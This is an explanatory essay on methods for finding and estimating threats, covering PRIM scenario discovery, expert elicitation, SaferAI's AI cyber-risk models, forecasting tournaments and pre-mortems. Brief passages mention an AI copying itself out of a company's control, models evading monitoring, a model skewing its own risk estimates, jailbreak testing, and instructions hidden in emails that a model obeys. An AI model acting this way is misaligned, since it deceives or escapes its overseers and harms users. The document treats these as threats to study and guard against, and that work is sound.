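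Scenarios fixed in advance can also be hard to change. The US armed services negotiate and approve a shared set of scenarios for defense planning. In *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, Popper (2022) describes how nobody wants to reopen the set once it is approved, partly because a new scenario might make one service's programs look bad. Any uncertainty missing from the set drops out of the discussion. Office politics can therefore narrow a list of threats even without any bias in what people remember.

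### How PRIM finds the failures

The most common algorithm for scenario discovery is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. Suppose a health ministry plans to limit the damage from ransomware by having hospitals restore their records from backups. Its model has five inputs: the number of attacks a year, the share of staff fooled by AI-written emails, the days it takes to notice an intruder, the age of the backups, and the number of technicians available. The ministry counts the plan as a failure if hospitals spend more than 500 days offline in total. Analysts run the model 1,000 times with different inputs, and the plan fails in 200 runs.

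PRIM looks for a "box", a range of values on one or more inputs, such as "more than 40 attacks a year and backups more than ten days old". It starts with a box that contains all 1,000 runs and shrinks it by peeling. At each step, it tries removing a thin slice, say a tenth of the remaining runs, from the low end or the high end of each input. Five inputs allow ten cuts, and PRIM makes the one that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. If the 100 runs with the fewest attacks include only 2 failures, removing those runs leaves 198 failures in 900 runs, which raises the share from 20% to 22%. PRIM then repeats the step on the remaining 900 runs, and after 18 cuts about 150 are left.

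The method is "patient" because it removes so little at a time that one poor cut does limited damage. Later cuts may still make some early ones unnecessary, so PRIM finishes with pasting. It tries adding thin slices back to each side of the box and keeps those that raise the share of failures.

PRIM also records the boxes it passes through, from largest to smallest, and the analyst chooses one of them. The analyst can then set aside the runs in that box and search the rest for a second box.

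### Choosing a box

Analysts judge a box by two ratios:

PRIM coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

density = failures in the box ÷ all runs in the box

If the ministry's box holds 150 runs and the plan fails in 120 of them, PRIM coverage is 120 ÷ 200, or 60%, and density is 120 ÷ 150, or 80%. The third measure is interpretability, meaning how easily people can understand the result. It has no formula, but fewer boxes with fewer conditions are easier to understand. These are four boxes the ministry might choose from:

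| Conditions | Runs in the box | Failures in the box | PRIM coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 168 | 84% | 56% |
| 2 | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 80 | 76 | 38% | 95% |

Tightening the box from two conditions to four removes 70 runs, 44 of them failures. The ministry could then say with more confidence that the plan fails under the stated conditions, but it would know less about where else the plan fails. High density is useful for deciding when to trigger an expensive emergency measure. A red team looking for weaknesses would probably prefer high PRIM coverage, or a second box. If a second box held 60 of the other 850 runs and 44 of the remaining 80 failures, the two boxes together would have 82% PRIM coverage.

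A density of 80% doesn't mean the plan has an 80% chance of failing under those conditions, because the analysts spread their runs across a range of assumptions without claiming that each was equally likely. If they had allowed up to 200 attacks a year instead of 100, more runs would have failed, though the actual danger would be the same.

Bryant and Lempert's *Thinking inside the box* (2010) described this approach systematically and applied it to a proposed US rule that 25% of electricity and fuel should come from renewable sources by 2025. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the free software toolkit EMA Workbench, imitates their analysis with 882 runs. The runs of interest were the 89 in which the rule was unusually expensive. PRIM found a box of 45 runs, all of them expensive, so the box has a density of 100% and a PRIM coverage of 51%. But it has six conditions, more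 than most committees could keep in mind during a discussion.

An algorithm that tries so many cuts will find a box even in random data. Bryant and Lempert therefore proposed statistical tests. One repeats the search on random subsets of the runs and counts how often it selects the same inputs. Another estimates the probability that a condition got into the box by chance.

CART, an alternative to PRIM, divides the whole space into regions that don't overlap. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often scores better on coverage and density, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

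### A water plan and an insurance law

Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND used the method for a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures. The agency counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the futures.

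Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures: a fall of at least 10% in rain and snow, a fall of at least 3% in how much of it soaks into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. The plan generally failed only when all three occurred together, so testing them one at a time would have missed the problem. These factors are also undramatic, and a workshop asked to name threats to the water supply might well have suggested an earthquake or a burst dam before a 3% change in how much water soaks into the ground.

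RAND then tested revisions. Keeping the same plan but checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acting if the gap grew too large, cut the number of failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more water from wet years. That version failed in 25 futures. A plan with every available improvement would have removed nearly all the failures, but it was harder to carry out. These figures come from the model, so they don't show how the plan has worked in practice.

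A second RAND study concerned terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to cover part of the insurers' losses from very large attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, RAND examined whether it saved taxpayers money, varying 17 uncertain inputs over thousands of model runs. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much of the uninsured losses Congress would choose to pay for afterwards.

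The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay for none of them and concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that the law saved money under almost any other assumption about compensation. The answer depended heavily on how politicians behave after a disaster, which people can easily overlook when they picture the attack itself.

Congress renewed the law. Lempert and colleagues, several of whom worked on these methods at RAND, say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but Congress might have renewed the law without it.

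The study also shows how people can use the method when they disagree about probabilities. Someone who thinks a large attack is twice as likely as the insurers estimate can check whether that changes the decision. They need to settle the disagreement only if it does, and then someone still has to estimate the probability, usually by asking experts.

### Picking a few scenarios that differ

A box may contain a hundred failures, but a committee has time to discuss only four. If it picks the four worst, they could be near duplicates, such as four futures with over 90 attacks a year and three-week-old backups. The four futures that differ most from one another could include some in which the plan works.

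*Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) uses optimization to look for a set of scenarios that both exposes a plan's weaknesses and covers a wide range of futures. A computer helps because there are about 65 million ways to choose four of the ministry's 200 failures. Carlsen and colleagues applied the method to infrastructure in three African river basins, the Volta, Orange and Zambezi, and added the selection criteria one at a time to see how each changed the choice.

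Scenarios chosen by hand are not necessarily very different from one another. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg examined the storylines behind a set of emissions scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and found that a more diverse set was possible. Some evidence also suggests that diversity leads to better plans. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) found that plans developed using several futures, selected for relevance and diversity, were more robust than plans designed for a single reference future.

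As with morphological analysis, these methods can tell futures apart only on the dimensions that the analyst included.

### Whether people decide better with such scenarios

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a way of managing a fishery with several conflicting goals and an uncertain future. Some used a decision tool that presented scenarios, and others one that presented forecasts. Only 5% of the available strategies held up in the worst cases (Lempert 2017, *Scenarios Emergent!*). The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

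This result supports using scenarios, but doesn't show that an algorithm chooses them better than a person does. Testing that would require giving one group scenarios from PRIM and another group scenarios written by experts. Paying more attention to the worst cases is also not always an improvement, because a person who plans around extremely unlikely cases may be neglecting probability.

*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments and a set of interviews on scenario discovery. The experiments concerned an improvement to the method that combines inputs, which can describe the failures more accurately with fewer conditions. Users liked it, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. For example, combining the prices of oil and gas is more intuitive than combining the price of oil with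 rainfall.

In the interviews, experts found scenarios from traditional methods easier to understand and more useful for deciding what to look at. They thought model-based scenarios contained more relevant information and were better for comparing options. These are opinions about usefulness, and the scenarios may not have improved the experts' decisions.

Being hard to understand is a serious drawback if it leads people to ignore the results. In *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, the psychologist Nicola Clayton (2026) argues that modelled futures often fail to prompt action partly because people can't easily imagine them. Turning them into stories helps, though stories can also mislead. She offers a framework rather than new experiments, but it suggests how vividness bias could return at the last step. If an analyst calls one box "Digital Blackout" and another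 "Old backups, few technicians", the first will probably get more of the committee's time. Giving every box a plain name and a description of the same length would reduce that advantage.

### What the model leaves out

The main obstacle is that scenario discovery needs a model and can find only failures that the model can produce. The ministry's model has no input for the company that stores the backups, so no run can fail because criminals attacked that company, and no box will include such an attack. Popper warns that assumptions modellers make openly at the start, to keep the calculations manageable, become less visible over time, even to people who understand the model.

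Bias can also enter through the input ranges. If the ministry's analysts remember 30 attacks last year and let the input run from 20 to 40, they won't learn what happens at 100. Widening a range takes little more than extra computing time, so analysts have no good reason to keep it close to recent experience.

Analysts can also vary the model itself. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes 100 structurally different versions of a climate-economy model and finds the best policy for each. It then ranks the 100 policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy performs in a given version than that version's best policy, and favors the policy whose largest regret is smallest. This helps when experts disagree about which of several known models is right, but it can't reveal a danger that all 100 versions omit.

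### AI questions with and without usable models

No published study seems to apply scenario discovery to an AI risk. The 2026 post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes building an open model for AI policy organizations and using PRIM to find where their strategies fail. Its author knows of nobody doing this. The post also warns that if many organizations adapt the same model, they may all be unprepared for the same event, whereas organizations that plan separately make different mistakes.

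*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for AI companies' safety policies, but doesn't run a model. It notes that these policies have no explicit response to some cases, such as an AI system that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. It proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for responding to each of a set of scenarios. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, so the registry would still depend on what the panel's members happened to think of. Scenarios drawn from incidents and drills would be added later.

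The method would be easiest to apply to a model's safeguards, because a red team can run the AI system itself instead of a simulation. The team could send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests that vary in language, length, disguise and number of earlier messages, and mark the ones that get dangerous help. Using PRIM, it might then find that most failures come from long conversations in languages other than English. The team would not have to guess how the chatbot works, but it would still have to choose what to vary, and the result might not hold for the next version.

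Analysts can also model cyberattacks and fraud, since they broadly agree on the steps involved, but the numbers are much less certain. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) notes that we may know AI can help with certain cyber tasks without being able to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks across an economy will become. Scenario discovery can handle this uncertainty because analysts can try a wide range of values.

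Insurers might supply some of the missing estimates. RAND's terrorism study took its attack probabilities from a company that advises insurers. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks for years, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

Several models forecast how fast AI will advance, mostly from trends in computing power and investment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), finds that influential models lack independent validation. It advises using forecasts to lay out a range of futures to prepare for, which is close to how robust decision making uses models. A government could run such a model to find how fast AI would have to advance for a planned law to come too late.

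No accepted model connects conditions to harm for scenarios in which AI systems pursue their own goals, people lose a shared sense of reality, or power gradually becomes concentrated. An analyst could invent one, but the results would mostly repeat its assumptions. If the model has AI take over whenever its abilities exceed one level and human oversight falls below another, PRIM will identify high abilities and low oversight as the conditions for takeover.

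## Expert elicitation

When records are sparse and there is no usable simulation model, analysts have to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining their probability judgements. The structure should keep a senior colleague, or a news story everyone has just read, from determining the answer.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps:

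1. Each expert receives the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons.
2. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and of the main arguments for higher and lower values.
3. The experts privately revise their estimates.
4. The group repeats this until the estimates settle, and the facilitator reports the result.

Three rounds typically take three to four months. A 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and several years. Saeri and colleagues used the same method for their survey on AI risks.

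In 1999, Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of people's separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They beat ordinary group discussions in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Many of these experiments used students answering general knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about specialists judging new threats.

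Experts who see the group's average tend to move toward it, whether or not it is right. A narrow spread of estimates in the last round is therefore weak evidence that the answer is accurate.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts study the question and make a private estimate, then see everyone's answers and discuss them. They then make a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these second estimates. Unlike in classical Delphi, the experts talk to each other directly. They don't have to agree, and the discussion is mainly for sharing evidence and finding out whether they understood the question differently.

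For each quantity, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Suppose an expert thinks that between 10% and 30% of ransomware attempts on hospitals succeed, with a best guess of 20%, and is 60% confident in that range. To compare the expert with others, an analyst can stretch the range to 90% confidence by multiplying each bound's distance from the best guess by 90 ÷ 60, which gives 5% to 35%. People asked directly for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow, and this format reduces the problem.

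*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on 14 future measurements at Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and scored their estimates after the measurements were made. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the second round improved both. Fraser and colleagues (2023) used a version of IDEA to predict which published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the study, and 84% of the predictions in their validation study were correct.

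In both tests, the answers became known soon enough to score the estimates. That is seldom possible for AI threats, so the evidence supports the procedure more than any particular estimate it produces about AI.

### Cooke's method

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Along with the real questions, experts answer calibration questions from their field, whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each one, they give a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

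Analysts then calculate two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For example, if only four of an expert's ten ranges contain the truth, the probability of so few hits is about 1 in 6,800. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since an expert who answered "between 0 and 100%" every time would never be wrong but would be useless. The weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts below a minimum accuracy get no weight at all. With invented scores and a minimum of 0.05, three experts would get these weights:

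| | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 71% |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 29% |
| Expert C | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0.0003 | 0% |

Expert C gives the most precise answers and might well dominate a meeting.

Experts are often poorly calibrated. In Colson and Cooke's 2017 analysis of 33 expert elicitation studies, 227 of 320 experts had an accuracy score below 0.05. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that forecasting skill doesn't correlate with citations or status, so reputation doesn't help identify the good forecasters.

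Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared ways of combining answers from 530 experts to 580 calibration questions. Compared with a plain average of the experts' medians, combining their full distributions and then taking the median improved the result by 46% with equal weights and by 65% with performance weights. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges, which any panel can do without testing its experts.

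Much of this evidence comes from the method's inventor. The 2015 article *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* questions whether weighting experts unequally is worth the extra effort. AI threats also lack good calibration questions. Analysts could ask about last year's ransomware figures, but an expert who knows them may still be poor at judging what a new AI model will change.

Plain averages can also be unreliable when experts estimate quantities such as damage. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that errors in experts' single-number forecasts are so often extreme that the average may not settle on a stable value as more forecasts are added. If nine experts put the damage from an attack at $1 million and a tenth says $1 billion, the median is $1 million but the average is about $101 million, so a ranking based on averages would reflect one person's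 opinion.

### How SaferAI estimates the risk from cyberattacks

In the methodology it published in December 2025, SaferAI chooses its scenarios from the 560 combinations described earlier, then uses IDEA. Murray and colleagues calculate expected harm from attempts, probability of success and damage, as in the earlier formula, but split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker.

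The first step is to set a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. The baseline draws on case studies and on base rates from police, government agencies and security companies, and a specialist reviews the result. Much of the data is two or three years old, which suits this baseline because few attackers used AI then.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then links the factors to what AI models can do. It uses five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For each task, experts assume that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and estimate the probability that an attacker with full access to that model would complete a given step of the attack.

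The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, such as getting into a network, gaining administrator rights and stealing files. Experts estimate the probability that each step succeeds, assuming the attacker has completed the previous one. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

One ransomware scenario has ten factors, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. Between rounds, they met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. SaferAI invited 43 specialists, and nine accepted.

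A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers by repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the annual harm is. Each run uses only one expert because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. Multiplying the averages for each step would ignore this and make the whole attack look too unlikely, as in the earlier example of skilled and amateur attackers.

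Using their models, the researchers estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of nine scenarios, but they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. The experts also estimated averages rather than worst cases, which probably understates the risk from rare catastrophes.

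Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, though some of the scenarios depend on it. If a model became much better at writing deceptive emails but no better at hacking puzzles, the estimates would not change.

### One reviewer and three false estimates

Murray and colleagues also tested whether their reviewers notice bad baseline figures. They gave one cybersecurity expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, after replacing three of them, and the reasons for them, with false ones:

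| Step | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a serious obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false estimates, and the researchers conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. But they had warned him that the scenario might contain false values, and ordinary reviewers would not expect any. They don't report what he thought of the nine genuine estimates. If he had decided whether to object to each estimate by flipping a coin, he would have caught all three false ones one time in eight.

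Even without false alarms, catching three out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The test also covers one person and one scenario, and some of the false values were far from the originals.

He suggested 60% for running malicious code, which is closer to the original 50% than to the false 85%. The false figure may have raised his estimate, or he might have given 60% without seeing it. SaferAI acknowledges in its cyber study that showing reviewers a finished model may anchor them. Asking reviewers for their own estimates before revealing the team's would avoid this and take only a little longer.

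### When to split a scenario into steps

Splitting an attack into steps gives experts narrower questions to answer. It can also show which step is the bottleneck, where a defence or a new test would be most useful. But a model with fixed steps includes only the routes its builders thought of. Suppose an attacker can get into a hospital's network through a deceptive email, a stolen password or an unpatched server, and each route works 20% of the time, independently. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A model with only the email route would give 20%. An expert asked the single question "how likely is the attacker to get in?" could consider all three routes, as well as any that nobody has listed.

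SaferAI leaves out a term for unlisted routes to keep its models simple. The researchers avoid splitting a step when they have data on how often attackers complete it but not on how. They also skip steps that an attack can succeed without.

People disagree about whether experts understand narrow or broad questions better. Murray and colleagues warn that experts may picture different mechanisms for each narrow step, so that the combined estimates don't describe a coherent attack. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one of the modellers worries instead that a broad question leaves each expert imagining a different scenario. Both problems can happen, and reading the experts' written reasons should show which one has.

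Adding steps also adds possible connections between factors. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Most current models treat the factors as independent because estimating the connections would add to the experts' work. In a workshop of 22 experts that Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026, participants doubted that the available data justified more detail. They thought the extra detail could create a false sense of accuracy.

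Splitting a threat into alternative routes tends to raise its estimated total probability, as support theory predicts. Following a single route step by step lowers the estimate because it leaves out the other routes. A team that uses different methods for different threats may therefore rank them wrongly, even if its experts are good.

### What forecasting tournaments show

The best-known attempt to compare experts with skilled forecasters on these questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised. These were the median estimates for AI:

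| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Participants argued for months, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasons, but the gap hardly narrowed. The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

In 2025 the institute scored the short-term forecasts whose outcomes were known. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, an AI system reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. People who did well on the short-term questions did not hold systematically different views about extinction from those who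 did worse, so we can't use the scores to decide whose long-term estimate to trust.

In a newer study with narrower questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but testing in 2025 found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched such a team. The median expert thought mandatory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models would reduce the 1.5% risk to 0.4%.

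These estimates are more useful for setting priorities than a single probability of doom, because they show how much risk a capability adds or a safeguard removes. But they are almost impossible to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 86% if it were 1.5%, so a decade without one would barely favour the lower figure.

Both tournaments suggest that experts on a danger can be poor at predicting the technology behind it. A committee can rely less on those predictions by asking what would follow if models gained a capability, then testing whether current models already have it.

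### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a set of linked questions chosen for how much their answers would change people's beliefs. An interviewer asks an expert which events in the next few years would most change their estimate of a long-term risk. The expert then estimates how likely each event is, and what the risk would be if the event did or didn't happen. Further questions branch from each answer.

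A simple way to score a question is the average distance the estimate would move:

average change = P(yes) × |P(risk given yes) − P(risk)| + P(no) × |P(risk given no) − P(risk)|

Suppose someone puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10% and considers two questions:

| | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do independent tests find that a model can evade monitoring? | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points |
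| Does an AI system seize control of a power grid? | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 1 point |

The power grid question is more dramatic, and a yes would change the person's mind far more. But the answer will almost certainly be no, which would teach them very little. Scoring questions this way gives a team a reason other than taste to prefer the duller one.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the method in 2024. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions, then asked eight superforecasters to estimate how much the answers would change their views on human extinction from AI. The average question that would be answered by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. That multiple is uncertain because only eight people provided the scores. The method also doesn't measure whether forecasters would be right to change their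 views.

Even good questions may do little to resolve disagreement. In another of the institute's projects, people worried about AI and sceptics looked for short-term questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow a gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one.

### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI had human experts for only one of its nine cyber scenarios, so it used a language model to estimate the effect of AI in the other eight. The model answered as five invented specialists, each with a different background. Where SaferAI could compare these simulated experts with human ones, their probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimates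 of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated that an AI model able to solve harder tasks would have less effect than a weaker one, which was inconsistent with their instructions.

Lorenz and Fritz tested panels of simulated experts on questions with known answers. The panels saw other AI agents' results on three hacking benchmarks and predicted how well another agent did. The two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

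Most of this accuracy depended on knowing the agents' names. Without names or descriptions, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.30 on one benchmark and negative on the other two. The models evidently had information about which agents were strong, which is useful but doesn't show that they can predict how a criminal group would use an agent.

Human experts are an uncertain standard too. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked two panels to estimate how likely attackers using various AI models were to develop working malware. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 5 points of the higher panel's, so they differed substantially from the lower panel's.

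Simulated panels are better suited to finding faults in the questions. Lorenz and Fritz noticed that most of their simulated experts had misread a question about ransom payments. The model's reasoning showed why, and clearer wording brought the simulated answers close to the human experts' answers. A team could run such a check in an afternoon before taking up any specialist's time.

Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that simulated experts are new and largely unvalidated, though many wanted to test them because human experts are so scarce. The workshop report also raises the problem of circularity, since the systems estimating the danger are the same kind as the systems being assessed. A more capable model might detect this and skew its answers. Policymakers may also distrust the results even if they are accurate. The report recommends combining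 simulated estimates with human oversight.

### Which steps limit availability and which spread it

If experts make their first estimates privately, the first speaker's example can't influence everyone else's. Base rates also help, because experts who start from the number of hospital attacks per year have less need to rely on the attacks they remember. If experts write down their reasons, a facilitator can see whether several of them were thinking of the same incident.

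The briefing given to experts can undo some of this. Murray and colleagues give their experts as much background as possible, including incident reports and similar past cases. Hemming and colleagues included past data only when it was public and necessary to make a question clear, because background information can steer the answers. A compromise would be to supply base rates at the start and withhold the case studies until everyone has made a first estimate.

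Discussion carries a similar risk, because the whole panel hears one participant's vivid story before the second round of estimates. IDEA keeps the estimates from both rounds, so analysts can find the threats whose estimates rose after discussion and check whether the experts' new reasons include evidence or only repeat the story.

None of these steps removes an error that the experts brought with them. If individual errors have a standard deviation of s, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, the error of an average of n experts has a standard deviation of

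s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

If individual experts' errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and are uncorrelated, the average of nine experts' estimates has a typical error of 6.7 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the experts trained in the same field and read the same news, the typical error is 14.9 points, and averaging a hundred such experts only reduces it to 14.2. Replacing a few of the nine with people from insurance, hospital administration or the police would probably help more than adding 91 similar specialists.

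In one of Lorenz and Fritz's comparisons of simulated experts, answers from different invented specialists on the same language model differed by 2.4 points on average, and by only 0.5 after the specialists saw a summary of each other's views. Answers from the same specialist on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Using several models therefore adds more variety than inventing more specialists, although the models may have been trained on much of the same text.

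A panel usually estimates only the scenarios on its list. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* describes one way to avoid this limit. Each participant submitted issues, and the group then anonymously scored, discussed and rescored them. A team choosing AI threats could do the same and ask for at least one scenario that has never been in the news.

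## Pre-mortems

A pre-mortem is another way to find threats that nobody has listed. The team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommends the exercise because people who see a problem during planning are often reluctant to mention it.

### The procedure

Klein describes five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
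3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally consider impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, people take turns reading out one new reason each, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager later goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Participants in a pre-mortem assume the plan has failed, so explaining why is part of their job, whereas anyone who answers when a leader asks what might go wrong in an ordinary review can seem disloyal.

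Klein gives the example of a project to supply new algorithms to military planners. One team member, who had said nothing during a long opening meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Suppose a company plans to release an AI model in March that can read and answer its users' emails. The leader of the pre-mortem asks staff to imagine that it is September and the company has withdrawn the model after serious harm, and to explain why. One engineer writes that criminals hid instructions in emails and the model obeyed them. Another writes that the filter for dangerous requests worked only in English. Someone from customer support writes that users' warnings went unread for three weeks because the company had moved the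 two people who handle them to its next launch. The company can then test the filter in other languages and keep those two people in place until the summer. A red team prompting the model would not have found the staffing problem.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Many guides to the method repeat this. His source is *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

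Experimenters asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. The timing made little difference, but people gave longer explanations when the event was certain. Collins, in *The premortem*, puts the increase at about 30% more reasons and points out that the experimenters did not assess the quality of the reasons.

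Certainty also made a larger share of people's reasons particular incidents, such as "the lead engineer quit in May", rather than general conditions, such as "the team was too small". A second experiment suggested that people were choosing a different type of explanation, not spending longer on it.

The paper therefore doesn't support the popular claim. If someone lists thirteen reasons instead of ten and the extra three are all wrong, the list is 30% longer but includes no more real risks. The results also suggest that the leader should say definitely that the plan has failed, but needn't ask people to imagine that it is already September.

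Later comparisons of the number of reasons had mixed results. In two experiments reported in 2017, people reviewed a plan either with a pre-mortem or by imagining the worst case. The number of reasons did not differ significantly among 72 people reviewing their own group's engineering plan, but the pre-mortem produced more among 82 people reviewing a complex and unfamiliar plan. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team with an hour to spare might do better to try each once than to repeat one.

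### Confidence in the plan

The evidence that pre-mortems make people less confident is stronger. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a pre-mortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or did none of these. The pre-mortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

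Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. If a plan has a 70% chance of working, a fall from 90% to 75% brings confidence closer to the true odds, but a fall from 70% to 55% makes it too low. We can't tell from the experiment which kind of fall occurred, because the students never saw whether the plan worked. The recovery in confidence is also hard to interpret, since a team may feel reassured by solutions that nobody carries out.

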